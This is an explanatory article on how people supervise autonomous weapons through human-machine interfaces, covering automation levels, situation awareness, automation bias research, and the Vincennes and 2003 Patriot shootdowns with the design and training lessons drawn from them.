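# Human-machine interfaces for supervising autonomous weapons: design, human control and ethics

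## How people supervise weapons that carry out tasks on their own

Some weapons, once launched or switched on, fly a route, guard an area of sky or search an area of ground without continuous steering, and in some cases also pick the target. People still supervise them, whether from a ship's control room, a trailer or a tablet in a trench. They use a human-machine interface, the displays and controls through which an operator learns what a weapon is doing and gives it orders. Engineers call this work supervisory control, meaning that a person gives orders to an automated system from time to time and monitors it in between. People supervise power stations, chemical plants and airliners in much the same way, and most of what researchers know about how well people do this job comes from those settings.

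In *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004), Mary Cummings, an MIT engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, wrote that satellite navigation and better control software let militaries launch weapons that need neither constant supervision nor manual control. Such a weapon needs a person only "when a change in a goal state is required". A goal change is an order that alters the target, area or mission of a weapon already in operation and leaves the weapon to determine how to carry it out. For example, the operator of a cruise missile picks a new target, and the missile's computer plans the turn. Cummings added that human decision-makers are even further removed when weapons operate in a swarm.

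People use the word "control" for steering a weapon, approving a shot, vetoing one and changing a weapon's goal, but these are different jobs. They differ in what happens if the operator does nothing because of confusion, overload or a dead radio link. A hand-steered drone probably misses. A weapon that needs approval doesn't fire, while one that fires unless vetoed goes ahead. A missile whose goal the operator could have changed continues to the target chosen before launch, even if a bus has since parked outside it.

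### The ten-level scale

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the standard scale of automation at MIT in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. The version that later researchers settled on is roughly as follows, with examples of weapons added at the most important steps.

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts. A soldier aims a rifle by eye.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
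3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one. Targeting software that puts a single building in front of an analyst, and can do nothing further, stops here.
5. It recommends one and carries it out if the person approves. An air-defence battery works at this level when it has picked out an aircraft and computed the intercept, and then waits for someone to press the button.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts. The US Army's Patriot air-defence missile can work this way.
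7. It acts, then always informs the person. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects warships, comes close to this in its automatic mode: the crew learns of an engagement more or less as the gun fires.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if the person asks.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides and acts alone and ignores the human. The US Navy's Captor mine sat moored to the seabed, listened for submarines and released a torpedo at one, and nobody could talk it out of it.

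At level 5 of the scale, management by consent, the system acts only after the operator approves. At level 6, management by exception, it acts unless the operator vetoes it in time, so an operator who does not respond allows the action instead of preventing it.

Military writers mostly use fewer terms. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot fire without a human decision, and "on the loop" if the weapon can fire but a human watches and can intervene. These labels are too coarse to judge a design by. "In the loop" covers everything from level 1 to level 5, including both an officer who spends a day building the case for a strike and one who clicks "yes" on a recommendation after a glance. "On the loop" doesn't specify how long the person has to intervene. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) reports that Patriot operators in the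 2003 Iraq war had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. An operator with ten minutes and a live picture would also be "on the loop".

One weakness of the ten-level scale is that a weapon can sit at several levels at once. Software may detect and classify an object without consulting anybody, then ask a person for permission to shoot. The decision to shoot is at level 5, but the person bases it on what the software reports and may have no independent way to check it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias: The Downside of Human-in-the-Loop* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a related problem, that over-reliance on a system can erode the user's ability to control it even where the user keeps the formal power to decide.

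### What the operator has to know

You can learn from a label or a level who makes the final decision, but little about whether that person knows enough to make it. Psychologists study this knowledge as situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer who later served as chief scientist of the US Air Force, developed this three-level model. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, applies it to a tactical commander. The commander first has to know the location and type of the forces in an area, then understand how a group of enemy aircraft affects the mission, and then predict where those aircraft will attack.

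An operator can fail at each level separately. Suppose a missile is four minutes from a warehouse and a bus has pulled up there. The operator might never notice the bus, might see it without realising that it is full of civilians, or might understand this but wrongly assume that the bus will leave before the missile arrives. A sharper camera helps with the first mistake, may help with the second, and does little for the third, which calls for something like a countdown or a projected arrival time.

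Awareness of the surroundings is half of it. The operator also needs a grip on the weapon itself, and here Puscas takes over three requirements from research on human-robot teamwork:

- Observability: the operator can monitor the weapon's status, such as where it is and which target it has.
- Predictability: the operator understands how it will behave, for instance what it does when the radio link drops.
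- Directability: the operator can influence it, by redirecting it or calling it off.

An abort button is meant to provide directability, but without observability the operator cannot tell when to press it. The weapon's behavior is also harder to predict the more it chooses for itself. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) points out that the user of a weapon that selects its own targets does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. The user can know in advance only the area and the target profile, which is the description that the weapon matches against its sensor data.

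Official rules ask for controls that operators can readily understand, and simplifying the interface sometimes works. Puscas describes studies of reconnaissance drones in which operators wanted to "fly the camera" and leave roll, pitch and yaw to the machine, so designers built the controls around the camera. But many engineers who study human cognition object to simplicity as a general rule, arguing that a clean display hides the system's complexity from the user without reducing it.

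International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places three basic duties on people who plan, decide on or carry out attacks. Distinction requires them to attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that limit civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be disproportionate. Boulanin and colleagues stress that these duties bind humans, not the weapon, and governments have argued for years over how much "meaningful human control" the duties imply. The duty to cancel or suspend depends most directly on the interface.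 If operators cannot see the target area or have no working way to stop the weapon, they cannot fulfil this duty after launch, so more depends on the decision to launch.

### Why watching a machine is hard

Human monitoring is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, though it is the usual defence of highly automated weapons. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about process plants and flight decks.

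Attention is the first thing to fail when people supervise autonomous weapons. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Air-defence shifts last much longer. An alarm can alert operators, but someone then has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

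Operators also lose skill through lack of practice. After months of monitoring, an operator takes over as something close to a beginner, usually when something has already gone wrong and the job demands more skill than normal. The operator also lacks a current picture of the situation. Bainbridge observed that plant operators who controlled the process by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to intervene at once has no time to do this and acts on minimal information.

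Even an alert person cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules correctly, because engineers install it to decide faster than a person and weigh more factors. The monitor can only judge whether the computer's decision looks acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate for the decision in the first place, it is unclear why it should override the computer's. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. Where engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, Bainbridge thought they should not build the process. A ten-second veto is hard to reconcile with this advice because it relies on a person to respond in time.

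Endsley later named the general pattern the automation conundrum. According to *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), the more autonomy designers add to a system, and the more reliable and robust it becomes, the lower the operators' situation awareness and the less likely they are to be able to take manual control when they need to. Other researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall farther. More reliable automation may still be safer, since a system that fails once a year and catches everybody off guard may well kill fewer people than one that fails every week under an alert crew. But the supervisor becomes less useful as a backup, so a designer cannot simply add the safety of a good machine to the safety of a good human. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) finds that Bainbridge's warnings still apply to AI and adds five more, including that people struggle to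 understand such systems and to see their limits.

Puscas mentions remedies such as having operators search the display for defined objects or anomalies, and sending them messages that prompt a status check. Endsley told Puscas in an interview that operators need meaningful tasks. Many researchers would lower the level of automation. Cummings supports this for decisions in fast-changing conditions, accepting a heavier workload to keep people mentally engaged. But the added workload can be too much. Bainbridge reported a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer was extra work.

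### Automation bias

Even an alert operator can make mistakes by trusting the computer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for or heeding evidence against it. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the computer did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow a computer's instruction despite available information that contradicts it.

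*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the experiment that writers on weapon interfaces tend to cite, and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes it in detail. Eighty students each completed eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. Their main job was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge strayed into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response, and on another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted.

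Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Cummings quotes these two percentages in one paper. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). The 65% has no comparison group because students without an aid had no instructions to follow.

In the 2006 paper Cummings instead reports that "39 out of 40 subjects" made errors of commission, and explains this as people who almost always followed incorrect directives. The number counts people who obeyed at least one wrong instruction out of six, which is a much lower bar. It is also slightly off: Skitka's percentages rest on 39 aided students, of whom one made no such error, so the count should be 38 of 39. And "almost always" is too strong. About 23% followed all six wrong instructions, while roughly a quarter followed two or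 fewer. (Skitka's discussion has a slip too, crediting the aided group with 65% accuracy on the silent events, where the averages work out at 59%.)

In the same data, the aided students did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, a result that critics of automation quote less often. On average, they gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the twelve it got wrong. Whether the overall gain justifies the added errors depends on what those errors are. It probably does for gauge readings, but with a weapon, one of the twelve events could involve an airliner.

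The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, yet many followed it even when the gauges contradicted it. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds. This finding is close to Cummings's worry that an interface can act as a "moral buffer" between users and the harm they cause.

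In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tested an on-screen warning by adding the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions for half the participants, and gave some of them a second crew member to share the monitoring. Neither made a significant difference. Only training affected how many wrong instructions people followed, and nothing Skitka tried changed the number of silent events they missed.

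The evidence is mixed on whether professionals are better than students in desktop experiments at catching a computer's errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulator trials in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, then said on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The results in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) were more encouraging. In that study, 236 West Point cadets identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then saw advice and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for young, university-educated members of the public. Those percentages include trials where the advice was right; where it was wrong, the estimated rates were about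 8% and 18%.

That is still far below Skitka's 65%, and the set-up may explain part of the gap. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the computer's, whereas Skitka's students were busy with a joystick when an instruction appeared. Kahn and colleagues also could not test errors of omission, because nobody had to notice something that the computer had missed. When the AI's advice was correct, the cadets had no advantage, and both groups failed to follow it in about 45% of trials, though some of that may be ordinary confidence in a first answer.

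## The USS Vincennes in 1988: a crew misreads its own displays

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. Aegis could track many aircraft at once but could not distinguish an airliner from a fighter. That morning the crew chose the target and decided to fire without any recommendation from Aegis. The case is near the bottom of the ten-level scale, where human control should be strongest.

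The main record is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), by a team under Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The team questioned the crew and examined the ship's data tapes, which showed what the radar measured second by second and which buttons most of the operators pressed, so it could compare what people remembered seeing with what their consoles had displayed. The tapes did not record the consoles of the captain and two senior officers, so nobody knows what those three had called up.

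### Seven minutes

Vincennes opened fire on Iranian gunboats at 10:13 Iranian time, after one group of them shot at its helicopter. It was still fighting them when Flight 655 took off at 10:17, 27 minutes late, from an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Distances below are in nautical miles, and altitudes are those the ship's system recorded at the time.

| Iranian time | Distance | Altitude | In the control room |
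|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles | 900 ft | The radar picks up the aircraft. An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy". |
| 10:18 | 44 miles | 2,500 ft | The crew questions an Iranian patrol plane to the west, which answers and promises to stay away. |
| 10:19 | 40 miles | 4,000 ft | The crew radios its first warning to Flight 655. |
| 10:20 | 34 miles | 6,160 ft | An operator reports a possible F-14 fighter. One of the ship's two guns jams. |
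| 10:21 | 29 miles | 7,000 ft | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. |
| 10:22 | 20 miles | about 10,000 ft | Captain Will Rogers holds fire. |
| 10:23 | 16 miles | 11,230 ft | The frigate Sides radios the last warning on the civilian distress frequency. Late in this minute, reports of a descent begin. |
| 10:24 | 12 miles | 12,370 ft | Rogers turns the firing key at 10:24:05. The first missile hits at 10:24:43, 8 miles away and at 13,500 ft. |

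Flight 655 was first labeled an assumed enemy because standing orders had crews treat every aircraft that took off from Iran that way. The operator in charge of identification checked the airline timetable, but it listed the flight's departure time as 9:50.

The F-14 identification came from a misleading reading. Aircraft carry a transponder that answers radio queries with a code. Flight 655 was sending an ordinary code that both civilian and military aircraft use, and the main Aegis computer never attached a military code to it. But on a separate indicator, the identification operator saw a military code that US intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. Fogarty worked out that this code could have come from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas, since the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. When the operator selected the airliner over the runway, the indicator began picking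 up replies from that distance. The zone it covered had to be moved by hand, and for almost 90 seconds nobody moved it, so it stayed at the airport while the airliner's symbol moved towards the ship.

Somebody announced the F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and another operator tagged it "F-14" on the large screen. One officer later jumped up and said "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft), and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. Meanwhile the ship was turning hard at 30 knots to bring its working gun to bear, and books and equipment were falling off the desks.

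The crew took the airliner's silence as a further sign that it was hostile. They had sent five warnings on a military distress frequency, on which the Navy's briefing said airliners would not answer, and four on the civilian one, which the pilot was probably too busy to monitor during the climb. Fogarty also judged the wording of the warnings ambiguous, because a pilot could not easily tell which aircraft the ship meant.

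In the last half minute before Rogers turned the key, the tactical information coordinator reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, and by the end he was shouting. The captain's air warfare adviser passed the report on as fact.

### What the displays left to the crew

The captain and his senior officers sat in front of four large screens, each 42 inches square. These showed a map with a symbol for each aircraft or ship, a line for its course and speed, and any tag an operator had typed. The large screens could not show live altitude, which appeared on a small read-out at each console alongside course, speed, bearing, range and transponder codes. The altitude was correct, but the read-out did not show whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to look twice and remember the first reading.

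The map on the air-warfare adviser's screen also showed the 20-mile-wide air corridor as a single line. Flight 655 was inside the corridor, about 3.4 miles from the centre. Rogers thought an airliner would fly exactly along the centre and counted the deviation as suspicious. Showing the corridor's real width would have made the deviation seem less suspicious.

### Bad displays or a bad reading of them

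When Fogarty's findings leaked, the title of Time's article, *Blaming Men Not Machines*, summed up the official view. Later writers on interfaces tend to blame the machines instead. Cummings attributes the shootdown to a poorly designed interface, and quotes an earlier writer's complaint that with no rate of altitude change displayed, the crew had to "make the calculation in their heads, on scratch pads, or on a calculator". Puscas also blames the display, and adds that overconfidence in Aegis kept the crew from challenging the system's identification.

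Because the testimony and the tapes disagreed so badly, Fogarty consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. His explanation drew on their view that stress, fixation on a task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major part. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way distorts new information to fit that belief. The crew had good reason to expect an attack, because Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend, and an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly hit the US frigate Stark the year before.

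The official record partly supports the critics of the interface. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider putting altitude on the large screens. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, went further in his endorsement of the report. After seeing a mock-up of the control room, he asked for a way to display "ascending" or "descending", and for the vital data to be in one place so that officers would not have to keep switching displays. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have confused the read-out's range and altitude figures, or called out shrinking ranges that others took for altitudes. Both mistakes are easier to make when a display shows only numbers than when it shows a picture.

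But a missing trend arrow might leave somebody unsure whether an aircraft is climbing; it doesn't explain why they would insist that it is diving. The displayed altitude kept rising, and the crew even read it out in its radio warnings, as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and wrote the first endorsement, pointed out that the air-warfare adviser had a read-out directly in front of him and could have checked it at a glance. The adviser testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Eighteen miles away on the Sides, whose crew was not in a gunfight, several people watched the same aircraft climb. Two recalled judging it to be an airliner, and the captain decided that it was no threat, though it was also not flying towards his ship.

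Overtrust in Aegis is the explanation that fits the record worst. Aegis made no identification for the crew to challenge, and Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the computer system. The crew believed one another over the machine, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias. A weaker version of the charge is plausible, because once a colleague's guess is on the large screen in the same lettering as everything else, it looks like data from the system.

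The airliner was climbing but flying towards Vincennes the whole time, and the shrinking distance was one of the captain's main reasons for firing. Cummings and Puscas also both wrongly write that it was moving away from the ship.

Fogarty never fully explained the reports of a descent. Based on the tapes, one possibility is that someone on Vincennes read another aircraft's data. Vincennes first gave Flight 655 the track number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number the Sides was using. At 10:21 a British warship's data link assigned 4474 to a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. A minute later, somebody on Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds, when that aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Two operators later remembered Flight 655 at 445 and 450 knots, although the timeline never has it above 385. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in the data link itself, but a person could still have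 keyed in the old number. This is a guess, and memory was unreliable that day, as when one man recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet that turned out to be the height of the falling wreckage.

It is also unclear how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought the last report "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, arguing that even without the F-14 label the aircraft would have stayed an assumed enemy and Rogers would have had to treat it as one. Crowe was not a detached judge, because he had first told the public that the plane was diving, at over 500 miles an hour and outside its corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. If Crowe was right, a perfect altitude display might not have saved Flight 655, because the crew needed proof that the aircraft was harmless and had under four minutes to find it. Crist moved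 to correct the order that made every aircraft from Iran an assumed enemy.

Several people approved the engagement, so a rule that a human must approve every shot would have changed nothing. The commander at headquarters agreed on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first. Rogers turned a key. The officer coordinating air defence had to press buttons in the right order, and got them wrong several times while the system kept returning the message "select weapon". Another operator pressed a button to authorise firing. But these approvals added no independent check of the evidence, because headquarters had no usable live data to verify the identification and the people on the ship relied on the same few spoken reports.

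### The Navy's redesigned displays

The shootdown led the Navy to set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) described its work on displays in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*. In baseline tests, experienced officers using existing equipment in a simulator made mistakes similar to those of the Vincennes crew. They confused track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept to their first judgement of a threat despite later information.

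The researchers decided against having the computer make more of the decisions. They took data that the ship already had and turned much of it from numbers into pictures:

- A track profile plotted an aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship, with its past path and the reach of both sides' weapons.
- A track summary gathered the key data on one aircraft. In the later version, an arrow showed whether it was climbing, level or descending.
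- A response manager laid out the planned actions, such as warnings, along a scale of distance and marked which ones the crew had taken.
- A "basis for assessment" panel listed the evidence for and against the current judgement, along with the assumptions behind it.

The last panel addressed problems of expectation as well as memory. For Flight 655, it might have shown the steady climb and the lack of fighter radar signals next to the label "F-14".

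Eight expert Navy teams, each built around a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, tried an early version in a simulator. Each team ran two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the new ones added. All were peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous aircraft and little time. With the new displays, the teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts at the early and middle checks, but not at the late one, when the dangerous tracks may have been obvious anyway. They were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and they spent less time asking one another for basic data. They issued about as many warnings with the new displays as without them. The officers rated the system's usefulness at almost 6 out of 7.

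These results are good for situation awareness, but they are weaker evidence that the system would protect airliners. Morrison and colleagues thought the evidence panel would make crews less likely to attack friendly or neutral aircraft, but they based this on the panel's design and the officers' ratings, and reported no count of mistaken attacks. Faster defensive action helps against a real F-14 but would not have helped Flight 655. The experiment also could not separate the effects of the individual panels, so it cannot show how much an altitude arrow would have helped. Two years later, *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays* (1998), by the same researchers, said that "significant work remains to be done" on designing such systems and training people to use them.

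## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: ten seconds to veto

Fifteen years after the Vincennes crew trusted one another over a computer that had the altitude right, US Army Patriot crews in the invasion of Iraq trusted a computer that was wrong. They shot down a British Tornado in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen on their own side. Of the eleven targets that US Patriot units engaged in that war, the other nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles.

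### What the crew sees

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control van in which two people run the engagement. When the radar detects an object, the computer compares its flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria and displays a symbol for the best match, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars and so threatens the battery. The battery also sends a radio query called IFF, for "identification friend or foe", and the computer treats the lack of a reply as a sign that the object is hostile. The crew can also see the object's flight history, but only if they request it, according to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004).

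The next step depends on whether Patriot is switched to semi-automatic or automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode, the computer ranks the threats and Patriot fires only with an operator's consent. In automatic mode, it works by exception, firing unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, thought the mode was a bad fit for crowded airspace at lower altitudes. The mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement. The Army at first told crews not to use it, then came to rely on it after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Kahn and colleagues report that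 Army guidance made automatic engagement the default by 2002.

### The Tornado

The missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot battery had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at it. The crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired in self-defence. The British board of inquiry's findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

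The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so a descending Tornado could match them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter, based on the known threat from Iraq. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power loss that the cockpit did not display. The battery could send encrypted IFF queries but lacked the codes for the simpler, unencrypted queries that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributing cause, although they would not have helped if the aircraft's whole IFF had lost power.

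The crew also lacked the wider air picture. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was on its own, not that it fired by itself.

The battery's mode is less clear. The Ministry of Defence doesn't name it, but writes that the crew launched the missile. Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides describe the shootdowns as "believed" to be automatic, and Hawley writes as if both happened in automatic mode. The evidence for automatic mode is much better in the F/A-18 case, so a person probably confirmed the shot at the Tornado, in which case the crew had no automatic launch to veto.

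Cummings's figure of ten seconds to veto has some support. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives "less than 10 seconds" for the Tornado decision. But the British figure is six times as long, and it comes from a board that had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from witnesses in both countries. Hawley's team had read documents from the official inquiries, so his number is also hard to dismiss. The two may have measured from different moments, perhaps one from when the object appeared and the other from when the computer had classified it, though neither explains this. Cummings also dates the war to 2004, a year late.

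US Central Command found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any further shot. Patriot units put their launchers on standby, so the computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire.

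On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk when Patriot displays showed an incoming ballistic missile. According to Hawley, radar interference had produced a false track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, which detected White's jet.

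Central Command gave a different account, The Washington Post reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told headquarters, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the unit it was defending. The reports reinforced one another, and headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles.

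The accounts disagree about whether anybody chose to shoot. If Central Command is right, people gave the order because three reports agreed, though all three came from Patriot units that could share the same faults. If Hawley is right, the director gave an order to fire without realizing it, because he didn't know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in.

Hawley's version better explains why the Army's board of inquiry wanted the director reprimanded for failing to terminate the engagement after launch, because that charge fits an accidental shot better than a deliberate one. Hawley thought the charge relied on hindsight. Central Command announced that it would not discipline anyone. Neither account includes how many seconds the director had.

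### Crews trained in drills

Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's team to find out how this had happened. Vane described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley concluded that the crews had mostly done what the Army trained them to do. Training emphasised drills, and a crew that could carry out the steps correctly counted as ready for combat. The Army's board criticised these "rote drills" and wrote that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to so limited a standard. Crews also learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Hawley writes that a series of tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but that operator training never covered this. Crews therefore had little basis for judging when to doubt a symbol on the display.

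Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so his diagnosis partly vindicates his own warning. But the British board agreed with much of it. The board found that the crew's training had focused on generic threats, not on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms.

Still, operators need evidence to judge well. Hawley attributes the shootdowns to automation bias, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little evidence that contradicted the computer. A more sceptical crew that also had no transponder reply and no air picture might well have fired too, since waiting could have meant losing the radar and the people around it.

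### How many seconds a veto needs

To veto a shot, an operator has to notice it, understand what the computer is about to do, check whether the computer is right, and press the button. The times below are invented for illustration. They assume an alert operator, and only the kind of check varies.

| Step | Reread the symbol | Call up the flight history | Ask headquarters by radio |
|---|---|---|---|
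| Notice | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Understand | 3 s | 3 s | 3 s |
| Check | 1 s | 10 s | 30 s |
| Act | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Total | 8 s | 17 s | 37 s |

An operator with ten seconds to veto has time only to reread the symbol, which is the information in doubt. The veto button works, but the operator has no time to learn anything that would justify pressing it. After hours of watching a quiet screen, the operator might take ten seconds longer to notice the symbol, which leaves no time even to reread it. A full minute is enough for all three checks, even with that delay.

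Yet on the British figure, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, and they still fired on a friendly aircraft. The computer had already counted the missing IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so the crew could not use it to confirm the symbol. A useful check uses information that the computer hasn't, such as word from an air controller that two Tornados are on their way home, but the crew was poorly placed to get that kind of information.

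The British board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A delay might therefore have saved the aircraft if the battery was in semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode, the battery might have fired before the computer reclassified the aircraft.

Crews saw other false tracks during the war. A Register article in the AI Incident Database quotes a reporter who was in a Patriot command post when a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" The computer corrected only some of these errors itself.

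On Hawley's account, more seconds before launch might not have helped in the F/A-18 case, because the director didn't know he had ordered the shot and so had no reason to veto it. A large "automatic fire" warning beside the launcher status might have protected White better than a longer countdown.

### The case for letting the computer fire

A Patriot battery that waits for a person to decide may lose its chance to fire at a ballistic missile. Iraqi missiles flew for three to seven minutes, according to the MIT OpenCourseWare slides, and a battery can use only part of that time. The coalition also wanted to hit them at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads, according to a report by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. The Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the missiles caused damage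 or deaths among coalition forces.

Hawley does not oppose automatic fire. Operators who approve shots one at a time could fall behind in a mass attack, and he warns that crews can trust the computer too little as well as too much.

In Iraq in 2003, however, Patriot faced only nine missiles in 30 days, among some 41,000 coalition flights. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even very rare mistakes could make up a large share of engagements. The two aircraft lost amounted to about one in 20,000 flights, but they made up 18% of everything that US Patriot units engaged. The Defense Science Board concluded that largely automatic operation, which would suit heavy missile attacks, was "a poor match" for this war, and called for more operator involvement and control.

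Letting the computer fire at ballistic missiles while people approve shots at aircraft is a compromise that works only if the computer classifies targets correctly. The batteries that engaged White's jet were in an automatic mode meant for ballistic missiles, and the false track was treated as a missile because the computer had classified it as one.

### What the Army changed

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, barred crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission, and that the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested during the war. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

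The Army then added a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When it is on, operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. It serves the same purpose as putting launchers on standby, without the drawbacks, so an order to make launchers ready should no longer also act as an order to fire.

The Army also tried moving the firing decision from the two-person van to a Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters, similar in concept to the control room of an Aegis cruiser. Hawley reports that in a 2006 test of this centre and new software, mistaken shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The test unit had completed its training events but had not reached the required performance.

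Instructors now use incidents like those of 2003 and teach crews how to query the computer's classification. Hawley's team went further and demonstrated training for real expertise with soldiers from an operational unit. Patriot units can now get the extra training equipment, but the Army largely left out the teaching method, which Hawley considered more important. In 2017 he wrote that courses were not substantially longer and that soldiers still left the job before becoming truly proficient.

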